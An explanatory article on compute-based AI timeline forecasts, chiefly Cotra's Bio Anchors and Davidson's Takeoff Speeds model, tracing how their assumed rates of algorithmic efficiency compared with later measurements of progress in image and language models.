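# How AI Forecasters Revised Compute-Based Models After Surprises in Algorithmic Efficiency

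## What is a compute-based AI forecast, and where do algorithms enter it?

A compute-based AI forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability by estimating when developers will be able to afford the computation to train it. The forecaster estimates how much computation the training would take, projects how much developers can buy each year, and finds the first year in which they can buy enough. Two such forecasts shaped much of the later debate. Both came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Ajeya Cotra posted the first in 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that its numbers could still change. Most people call it Bio Anchors, because Cotra inferred how much computation AI would need from comparisons with biology. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) kept the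 basic approach and added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. It is known as the Takeoff Speeds model.

Computation appeals to forecasters because it is easier to count than ideas or data. *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a guide to Cotra's report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, adds the historical reason that many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old before researchers had the hardware to make them competitive. But computation may not be the bottleneck. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky broadly endorsed Cotra's method but pointed out that training also takes researchers, experiments and some way of letting a model practise a task a huge number of times. If any of these proved prohibitively hard to provide, Cotra's dates would be too early.

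### The inputs

Compute-based forecasts measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that developers use to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) over many examples. For language models, a common approximation is six FLOP per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (Crox, 2025) uses this rule to estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model when Cotra was writing, took about 10²³. Forecasters usually express such differences in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so Llama 3.1 405B used about 2.5 OOM more training compute than GPT-3.

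The training compute available to a developer is the product of three factors, which Alexander (2026) lists in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*: the money that companies will spend on chips and data centres, the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and the length of the training run (the same chips do more arithmetic if they run for longer). Cotra and Davidson left out the length of training runs, a simplification that Alexander considers reasonable for the time.

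Algorithms enter as one more multiplier. Algorithmic progress, which Davidson and some others call software progress, is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, from better methods or data. If researchers reach the same capability with a third of the FLOP, each FLOP is worth three used with the old methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from algorithms since some base year. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with the methods of 2025 might be worth ten with the methods of 2020, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would count as 10²⁶ effective FLOP.

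The last input is the training requirement, which is the effective compute needed to train AI of a given level. A forecast can treat algorithmic progress as either raising effective compute or lowering the requirement, and the date is the same either way as long as the progress isn't counted twice. The size of the requirement also depends on which year's algorithms it assumes. Cotra states requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, while the interactive version of Davidson's model uses 2022 as its base. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same requirement is nine times larger when stated in 2020 algorithms than in 2022 algorithms, a difference of nearly one order of magnitude.

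The framework assumes that some amount of compute, however enormous, would have been enough to train AGI (AI that can do essentially all cognitive work) with the ideas of 2020. Davidson lists this strong assumption among the framework's limitations. Under this assumption, better algorithms only reduce the compute needed. The framework can't represent a discovery that lets AI do something no amount of compute could have achieved with older algorithms. Forecasters still use effective compute despite this limitation. The 2026 model from AI Futures, a group that publishes regular timeline forecasts, expresses the requirement as an amount of effective compute, although it derives that amount from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

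### The formula

If growth is steady, the whole forecast fits on one line:

years to the milestone = log₁₀(requirement ÷ current effective compute) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth of compute × yearly growth of efficiency)

The numerator is the distance still to cover, in OOM. The denominator is the speed, in OOM per year.

Suppose the requirement is a million times today's effective compute, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude (OOM). If training compute grows fourfold each year and algorithms don't improve, effective compute grows by log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6 OOM a year, and closing the gap takes about 10 years. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, effective compute grows twelvefold, or about 1.08 OOM a year, and the time falls to about 5.6 years. These rates are close to recent ones. Crox, using Epoch AI's data, works with 4x to 5x a year for training compute and about 3x for algorithms. At 4x and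 3x, algorithms contribute about 44% of the growth in OOM, and a forecaster who ignored them would predict a date more than four years too late for a gap of this size.

In practice, nobody knows the requirement to within a few orders of magnitude, and nobody expects growth to stay constant for decades. Bio Anchors mainly addresses the uncertainty in the requirement, and the Takeoff Speeds model mainly addresses the changes in growth.

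### Bio Anchors

Cotra treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asks how much computation it took to produce one. Because there is no single sensible answer, she uses six estimates, gives each a probability distribution, and weights them by plausibility. Epoch AI reports the following medians and weights.

| Anchor | Basis of the requirement | Median FLOP, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
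|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like processing power, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for short horizon, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
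| Neural network, long horizon | As for short horizon, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. (Sources disagree on one of the weights: Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, gives Cotra's figure for the short-horizon anchor as 20%.)

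Cotra gives most of the weight to the neural network anchors. She starts from an estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second and assumes that a transformative model would need to be about ten times as big as a brain, to allow for a less efficient design. She then estimates how many parameters the model would have, using ratios found in existing neural networks, and how many training examples it would need, using the observed relation between parameters and training data. The computation needed for each example depends on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. This may be a second for guessing the next word, but could be months for running a research project. Cotra named this length as her largest source of uncertainty, and Karnofsky reports that technical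 reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious.

On the supply side, Cotra projects three trends. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen by 6 OOM. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Algorithmic efficiency doubles about every two to three years, a deliberately cautious estimate, up to a ceiling that varies by anchor. Together, these trends increase effective compute by roughly 2.5x a year, or 0.4 OOM. The probability of reaching the milestone by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution at or below the effective compute a developer could afford that year.

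Strictly speaking, this forecast predicts when the computation will become affordable. Epoch AI describes it as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival date, because training one giant model is an unusually brute-force method and someone may find one that needs less computation.

### The Takeoff Speeds model

Cotra enters the growth rates by hand, whereas Davidson makes them depend on what AI can already do. He starts from the same product (software × FLOP per dollar × dollars) and runs a simulation in small time steps. At each step, the effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. In his best-guess scenario, 10³² effective FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and 10³⁶ is enough for all of them. Davidson calls this difference the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, though he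 finds anything from about 1 to 8 plausible.

AI then takes over its share of the work, both in the wider economy and in research on chips and algorithms. If it can do half the tasks in a field, people concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Output may rise further because developers can run many copies of the AI, until the tasks left to humans limit further gains. With Davidson's guess about how tight that bottleneck is, the total gain is between twofold and eightfold. Faster research improves algorithms and hardware, and a richer economy can pay for larger training runs, so the next step of the simulation begins with more effective compute than it otherwise would. Spending also accelerates after a threshold of about 6% of tasks, which Davidson calls "wake up", when investors grasp what is at stake.

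Davidson fits a standard model from growth economics to past data and finds that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brings about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Each further doubling of efficiency therefore takes more spending than the last. He calibrates this estimate to a historical pace of algorithmic progress as cautious as Cotra's. Because progress also depends on research spending, it is partly an input to the forecast and partly a result of it.

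In the simplest version, with no help from AI, crossing a gap of 4 orders of magnitude at an average of 0.5 a year takes 8 years. A more careful account of human investment raises this to about 12 years. Adding the feedback loop, in which AI does part of the research, lowers it to about 5. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference between his dates and Cotra's to this kind of speed-up and about two to faster growth in spending, with some smaller factors partly offsetting these.

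### The headline dates

Sources give slightly different medians for both forecasts, and the two do not refer to the same milestone.

| Forecast | Median or central date | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, rounded by Cotra | 2050 | Transformative AI |
| Bio Anchors, model output as Epoch AI gives it | 2052 | Transformative AI |
| Bio Anchors, as Davidson gives it | 2053 | AGI, in his comparison |
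| Bio Anchors, as Karnofsky gives it | about 2055 | Transformative AI |
| Takeoff Speeds, 10,000 simulations | 2043 | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks |
| Takeoff Speeds, best-guess settings | 2044 | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks |
| Takeoff Speeds, original interactive version, as Crox gives it | about 2040 | Full economic automation |

Transformative AI means AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra describes this as economic growth ten times faster than today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years. Alexander's earlier summary, *Biological Anchors*, and Epoch AI both give the forecast date as 2052. Accounts differ by up to five years, which is small compared with the range of the forecast itself, from a 10% chance by 2031 to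 a little under 80% by 2100.

Davidson's milestone is more demanding. AI "could readily automate" a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary adjustments and could do so within a year. There must also be enough computation to run AI in place of everyone who now does the work, but nobody needs to have deployed it. He assumes that reaching this milestone takes 1 OOM more training compute than transformative AI, so the ten years between 2053 and 2043 somewhat understate how far the added feedback moves the date. The 2040 date comes from Epoch AI's website for the model, where visitors can enter their own parameters. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the website. One possible reason for the earlier date is an option that lets developers make up for a smaller training run by using more computation when running the finished AI. Davidson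 found that this option makes his best-guess date about five years earlier.

### Errors in the requirement and errors in the rate

A forecaster who sets the compute requirement ten times too high overstates the gap by one order of magnitude (OOM). At twelvefold yearly growth, this makes the forecast about 11 months too late, whether the true gap is 6 OOM or 12.

A mistaken growth rate, by contrast, compounds every year. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year but a forecaster assumes 1.5x. Projected effective compute is then too low by a factor of two after one year, 32 after five, and about 1,000 after ten, which is more than the distance between Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors. If training compute grows fourfold a year throughout, the mistake makes the forecast date about two years too late for a gap of 6 orders of magnitude, and more than four years too late for a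 gap of 12.

Alexander makes a similar point about Bio Anchors. He argues that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, and that dropping all but the most plausible would barely change the result, though much of the criticism was aimed at the stranger ones. This seems right about the average, but it is less convincing as a claim that the compute requirement hardly matters, since someone who believed in a single anchor would get a very different date. In Davidson's comparison, raising the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁶ FLOP moves the Bio Anchors date from 2043 to 2050, and raising it to 10³⁹ moves the date to 2062.

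Those shifts are so large partly because growth in Bio Anchors is slow. Crossing the 13 OOM between the lifetime and evolution anchors takes about 33 years at 2.5x a year, but only about 12 years at 12x. Underestimating algorithmic progress therefore makes the forecast date too late and makes the choice of anchor look more important than it is. In the Takeoff Speeds model, it also delays both the point at which AI begins to contribute to research and the acceleration that follows.

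## How did the early forecasts set the rate of algorithmic progress?

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image classifiers, then lowered it because she expected transformative AI to be a harder target. Davidson replaced her fixed rates with a model of research spending, but he fitted that model to historical data that showed similarly slow progress.

### The study of image classifiers

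In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI measured how much less computation it took in 2019 to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the present wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard test in which models label photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown retrained about a dozen later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the FLOP each had used by the time it reached that accuracy.

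EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. It took 22 times fewer passes through the training images, with half as much arithmetic in each pass. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed for AlexNet's accuracy had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.68x a year. Only six of the models they studied, including AlexNet, were the most efficient of their time, so the trend is based on six data points.

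Some of the choices behind the 44x figure were fairly arbitrary. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x, and the halving time a little under two months longer. The learning rate schedule, which controls how quickly the adjustments to a model's parameters shrink during training, had a larger effect. Smoothing it often made the newer models look two to four times more efficient.

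Hernandez and Brown thought that 44x was probably too low as a measure of algorithmic progress. Their method only measures progress after someone has reached a capability, so it leaves out the ideas that made the capability possible. In their example, scaling up DQN, an older game-playing system, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo did. A comparison that starts with AlphaGo misses that reduction.

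Hernandez and Brown also found faster progress in other fields. In machine translation, the compute needed for a fixed quality fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. Progress was faster still in the board game Go and the video game Dota. They warned against comparing these two rates directly with the ImageNet trend because the measurements covered a year or less and each came from a single research group.

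### Cotra's discount

Cotra had two other sources besides the 16-month figure. One was a benchmark of commercial software for mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation problem, where solving times on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months over 21 years. Hernandez and Brown, who reported this result, cautioned that the head of a company selling such software had designed the benchmark. The other source was a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of algorithmic progress in six domains. Cotra chose not to study it in detail because it mostly predated deep learning, and relied on a summary from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her. Christiano thought the survey was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

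Cotra then chose halving times of 24 to 42 months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reproduces her reasoning. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks, such as ImageNet. But nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train one, and any reduction would have to carry over from other work. She added that halving this compute might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

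Both arguments for slowing the rate are reasonable, but Hernandez and Brown had given reasons for a faster one. Cotra did recognise "breakthrough" progress, which makes an impossibly expensive model feasible and resembles the gains Hernandez and Brown could not measure. She treated it separately from the incremental progress that her halving times describe. She also wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to slow the rate, and that some readers would prefer to speed it up.

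She set a different rate and a different ceiling for each anchor:

| Anchor | Halving time | Yearly efficiency gain | Maximum total gain | Years to the maximum at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 1.22x | 2 OOM | 23 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 years | 1.26x | 2 OOM | 20 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1.26x | 3 OOM | 30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 years | 1.41x | 3 OOM | 20 |
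| Neural network, long horizon | 2 years | 1.41x | 4 OOM | 27 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 1.41x | 5 OOM | 33 |

Hadshar, who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to compare Cotra's inputs with those of other forecasters, quotes Cotra's explanation for the differences. If AI needs relatively little compute even with 2020 algorithms, as the lifetime anchor implies, then better algorithms should have less compute left to save, and those savings should be harder to find.

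At Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, the medium-horizon anchor would reach its ceiling of 3 OOM after about 13 years, and algorithms would contribute nothing further. Raising the rate but keeping the ceilings would therefore change the later dates less than the growth formula implies.

At 3x a year, the more recent figure that Crox uses, compute needs fall by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet trend gives 0.23, and Cotra's two-year halving time gives 0.15. About three-quarters of the gap between Cotra's rate and the recent figure was therefore already in the ImageNet trend, and Cotra's discount added the rest. Hadshar offers some support for this, since applying a rough version of the discount to other people's estimates of the halving time made little difference to the dates Bio Anchors produced.

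*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the measured rate of progress was low because matching AlexNet had become an easy target, for which researchers had already found most of the savings. Hernandez and Brown had partly checked for this by using a harder ImageNet target, the accuracy of the 2015 model ResNet-50. The halving time was 17 months, close to the 16 months they had measured for AlexNet. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) nevertheless makes the same criticism of the AlexNet threshold and, using a different method, estimates a halving time of about nine months. Its 95% confidence interval runs from less than 4 months to more than 25, so it includes both the 16-month estimate and the faster of Cotra's rates.

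Cotra acknowledged that her estimate of algorithmic progress was weak. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, adding that she had spent less time on this than on any other part of the model. When she posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, she said she had so far focused mostly on the framework's structure.

Two years later, other forecasters were still using the same few data points. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Its question about algorithms was how much training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by 2024 and 2030. Hadshar reports that some participants extended the 44x trend to get 382x by the end of 2024 and 9,768x by 2030. Others expected such a fast rate to fall back towards normal. One noted that nobody had submitted an entry to OpenAI's public page for new efficiency records,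 which might mean that researchers had lost interest in the measure.

### Davidson's research model

Davidson's 2023 model ties algorithmic progress to cumulative research instead of using a fixed halving time. Each doubling of cumulative research brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so a year in which cumulative research doubles brings an efficiency gain of about 2.4x. If cumulative research grows by only 32% in a year, the gain is 1.41x, the same as Cotra's faster rate.

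This is an improvement on a fixed trend, but the figure of 1.25 still depends on the history used to estimate it. If cumulative research had been growing by 32% a year while efficiency rose 3x a year, the figure would be about 4. Research may have grown faster than that, which would lower the figure. But for any given growth in research, underestimating past progress makes future research look less productive.

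### Early critics

In 2022, Hobbhahn proposed halving times of 1.3 to 1.6 years, or a gain of about 1.5x to 1.7x a year, which is roughly Hernandez and Brown's trend without Cotra's discount. His adjusted version of Bio Anchors had a median of 2036, against Cotra's 2052. Algorithms can't explain all 16 years of the difference, because he also moved weight towards some of the anchors that require less compute and assumed a model about a third as powerful as the brain, where Cotra had assumed one ten times as powerful. His "aggressive" version, with a median of 2032, still assumed that efficiency would at most double each year.

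Alexander had also tried the Hernandez and Brown rate in his 2022 review *Biological Anchors*, but at the same time he slowed the fall in hardware prices, cut the maximum spending and changed the weights on the anchors. Together, these changes moved the median later, to about 2065. Neither exercise isolated the effect of algorithms.

Hobbhahn also complained that Cotra had entered single values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices instead of probability distributions. Suppose the remaining gap is 10 OOM and everything except algorithms contributes 0.25 OOM a year, close to Cotra's assumption. Closing the gap takes 18 years if the halving time is one year, 25 if it is two years, and 30 if it is 3.5 years. A forecaster who enters only the two-year figure leaves out this uncertainty and will usually give too little probability to early dates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggests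 that using distributions might have led to a formal sensitivity analysis, which could have identified algorithms as a crucial input. That seems plausible, although a distribution centred on the old estimate might still have given a 3x yearly gain very little probability.

The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate report depended mostly on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper, as it had under Moore's law. If that continues long enough, somebody will be able to afford the computation required by even the highest anchor. Nostalgebraist also noted briefly that the forecast of algorithmic progress depended on one paper about ImageNet classifiers, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things".

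Cotra's settings support the point about hardware for the later part of the century. She capped the fall in the price of computation at 6 orders of magnitude (OOM), more than she allowed algorithms to contribute under any anchor. In the first couple of decades, though, algorithms add about 0.15 OOM a year under the anchors with most of the weight, slightly more than the 0.12 from cheaper hardware. Nostalgebraist's aside about algorithms therefore proved more important than the main argument, and Alexander makes much the same point in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

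Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in December 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the brain's requirement is almost useless for estimating an AI's. He also expected developers to reach AGI through an approach that nobody yet knew how to carry out, and he denied that a halving time could represent such a change.

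Yudkowsky tested Cotra's rate by running it backwards, in an argument that *Biological Anchors* quotes. If compute needs halve every two to three years, a developer using only techniques from 2017 or earlier, without the transformer design behind modern language models, should have been able to match OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, with about twice the compute. A developer using 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo. Yudkowsky thought neither claim was remotely true.

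One explanation is that old methods improve with more compute only up to a point, and new ones extend the range. Christiano gave the example of chess, where a competitor with modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost more than 1,000-fold, so hardware mattered much more by this measure. But software matters far more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs practically can't reach it. The measured contribution of algorithms depends heavily on which level of performance the researcher holds fixed. Hernandez and Brown used the level at the start of their period, which tends to make algorithms look less important.

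Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, replied to Yudkowsky that deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs, and that it would be odd to be confident that something else would dominate by 2040. So far Karnofsky looks right about this. Looking back in 2026, Alexander sees no shift of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to predict. Yudkowsky's belief that AGI would probably come well before 2050 has held up better. He argued partly that either deep learning would succeed quickly or its slowness would give researchers time to find a replacement.

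### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky wrote a more general defence, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, in about 2021, before Hobbhahn's critique. In it, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He called the projections of algorithms, hardware and spending "very simple", with a lot of room for improvement, and accepted that an algorithmic breakthrough could bring transformative AI much sooner. But he used Bio Anchors to decide which probabilities were hard to defend. He did not think it was meant to find the most likely year, in the way that a climate model is meant to find the most likely temperature.

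For 2036, he gave a probability of at least 10% and had little sympathy for anyone who went above 50%. For 2060, when developers should be able to afford enormous training runs, he gave 50% and found anything outside 25% to 75% hard to understand. For 2100, he gave two in three.

This defence works better for some of these limits than for others. If algorithms improve faster than Cotra assumed, the compute for transformative AI becomes affordable sooner. That strengthens the argument against going below 25% for 2060, but it weakens the argument against going above 50% for 2036, which partly depends on compute remaining too scarce for long-horizon training. Bio Anchors was therefore fairly safe for estimating how late transformative AI might come, but poor for estimating how early. And people, including Cotra, did use it to pinpoint a date; her median was 2050.

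### Cotra's 2022 revision

Cotra moved that median to 2040 in August 2022, a date Hadshar confirms, and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed seven main reasons roughly in order of importance.

The first three changes concerned the training requirement. Cotra had previously pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, because it would soon lead to AI that could do the rest. Such a model could be smaller and would need less training on long tasks. She also no longer thought that the first transformative systems would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main reason for expecting long horizons. Finally, she gave explicit weight to the possibility that something close to a scaled-up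 language model would suffice, with a horizon of about one second.

Another reason was that Cotra corrected her estimate of the price of computation. She had based her 2020 figure on an ageing Nvidia chip at public rental prices, and had assumed that developers used only about a third of its capacity. With newer chips, bulk discounts and better use of the hardware, a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had thought. At the growth rate in Bio Anchors, an increase of that size would take about two and a half years. She changed the starting price but not the rate at which she expected hardware to improve.

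She also noted that deep learning had continued to improve with scale and that progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' expectations. Better algorithms may have contributed, but she did not try to separate their effect from that of larger training runs.

Cotra explicitly mentioned algorithms only in her fourth reason. She said that she had projected algorithms, hardware and spending as simple trends without much thought. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more money for research, and early AI systems to automate some of that research, so that both algorithms and hardware would improve faster than the historical trend. She credited Davidson with working out the details. She had changed her view of how progress might accelerate, but she offered no new measurement of how fast algorithms had already been improving. In the comments, a reader asked whether she still assumed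 that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since more recent data suggested a doubling every year.

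## How fast is algorithmic progress, by later measurements?

Later measurements of algorithmic progress are well above the 1.2x to 1.4x a year that Cotra assumed. Most central estimates published since 2022 fall between 2.5x and 20x a year, and one reaches 57x. Some of this spread comes from poor data, and the rest from researchers measuring different things. The highest figures do not measure what a compute-based forecast needs.

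Frontier progress is the efficiency gain of the developers who set the best capability level. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a level that someone has already reached. If the best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a rival matches it a year later with 10²⁴, catch-up progress was tenfold. Researchers can observe this directly. To measure frontier progress, they would need to know how good the leader's next model would be and how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same level. Nobody trains a matching model with the old methods, so researchers have to infer frontier progress.

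Catch-up is probably faster because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and can copy published methods. It can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an example from Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

Forecasters use compute-based models to estimate when someone will first be able to train AI of a given level, so they need the frontier rate. A government worried about who else could soon build a dangerous model needs the catch-up rate.

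### Two methods

Nearly all the estimates are based on existing models, and researchers need each model's training compute, capability and release date. Leading developers often keep the compute secret. Capability is hard to track over long periods because models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark.

The simpler method is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had needed, and plot their compute against their release dates. The slope of a line fitted to these points is the rate of progress. Hernandez and Brown used a version of this method, though they retrained the models themselves.

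A trend line of this kind often passes through only a few models, so one unusual model can badly distort it. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models alone would imply that efficiency improves about 240-million-fold a year.

The result also depends on the capability level chosen, as in Christiano's chess example. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the choices of capability level and benchmark can together change the estimate about tenfold.

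The other method is to fit one statistical equation to all the models, relating capability to compute and date, and calculate the rate of progress from the fitted coefficients. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* introduced this approach, and its nine-month halving time corresponds to 2.5x a year. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that the method in effect averages over capability levels, so researchers don't have to choose one. But it needs a lot of data and assumes a particular scaling law, a formula for how performance improves with model size and data. If the formula is wrong, the rate may be wrong too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the usual formula misspecified because algorithmic gains have mostly favoured large training runs.

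### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The most widely cited estimate uses the statistical method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use about 231 of them. Their measure of capability was how well a model predicts the next word in standard collections of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. They started from a known scaling law:

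L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants estimated from data. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by efficiency factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. For example, if a 2020 model has the same error that the formula gives for a 2018 model with nine times the compute, efficiency has grown by 3x a year.

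They tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each on models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, efficiency improved 2.7x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. At that rate, matching an existing model takes half as much compute after 8.4 months (the interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3). When they pooled the ten best versions, the central estimate barely changed, but the interval for the yearly gain widened to between 1.6x and roughly 250x.

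They also checked whether progress had sped up after any year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017 showed a pronounced difference. The test could have missed a modest acceleration, but it gives some reason to think Cotra's rate was already too low when she chose it in 2020.

The estimate covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. The estimated trend compounds to a gain of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues never directly observed a gain of even 10,000x. They note that such a gain would have been hard to observe because few early researchers trained language models with very large amounts of compute.

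### Whitfill's criticism

The equation gives every model released on the same date the same software quality. Whitfill (2025) objected in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is hard to believe, since it would mean that Anthropic, xAI and university groups all had equally good algorithms in 2025. Differences in algorithm quality bias the estimate if they are related to how much compute or data each developer uses.

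The bias can go in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the estimated effect of data includes improvements that came from the methods, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. But a developer with better methods may need less data to stay ahead, which would make the estimated effect of data too small and the estimate of algorithmic progress too high.

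Whitfill found a sign of the second problem. The estimated rate is the yearly improvement with data held fixed, divided by the improvement from using more data (the exponent β in the formula). Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04, but it is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays the same. If the experiments are right, the estimated yearly growth rate is about nine times too high.

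The correction divides the exponential growth rate by nine. That rate is about 0.99 a year for a gain of 2.7x, so the corrected rate is 0.11, or a gain of about 1.1x a year. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument and noted that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the size of the models in their dataset.

In a simulation with the real dates and dataset sizes, Whitfill set the true gain in data efficiency at about 1.6x a year. When better methods were paired with more data (a correlation of 0.5), the statistical estimate was 1.2x. When they were paired with less data (a correlation of −0.5), it was 2.5x. The exact results depend on how much Whitfill assumed developers differ, but errors this large would matter in a forecast.

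Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, relaxed the assumption that Whitfill criticised. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation gives each of ten major developers its own level of efficiency. They found that some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same score.

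After allowing for these differences, Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by the whole field raised efficiency 7.5x between the first period in their data (late 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025). That is about 3.5x a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods.

The agreement with Ho and colleagues is weaker evidence than it appears. In the full regression, efficiency stopped improving after the middle period. Among the major developers alone, the gain over the whole span was only about 2.2x and was not statistically significant. The method also treats each developer's advantage as fixed, so it does not count a developer's private improvements over time as shared progress. Mertens and colleagues also excluded reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering.

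Whitfill also estimated algorithmic progress with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their result as a continuous growth rate of 1.27 a year, or 3.6x annually, with a 95% interval of about 2x to 37x.

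### Faster estimates from recent models

Estimates that use many benchmarks and more recent models tend to be higher. Because each benchmark is useful for only a short time, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, so the scale allows comparisons between an old model and a new one even if they have no benchmark in common.

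To turn capability into a rate of algorithmic progress, they also needed to know how much extra compute increases capability. They estimated this from families of similar models, such as Meta's Llama models, and the result depends heavily on the family. Epoch AI reports that their main method gives 6x a year, with 95% intervals that span 2x to 50x across families. A simpler regression gives 20x, more than three times the main estimate, and fitting lines gives about 10x, with individual results from 2x to 400x.

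In December 2025, Aaron Scher published an estimate specifically of catch-up progress. Scher combined Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gave progress of 16x a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data gave 57x, which Scher rounded to 60x.

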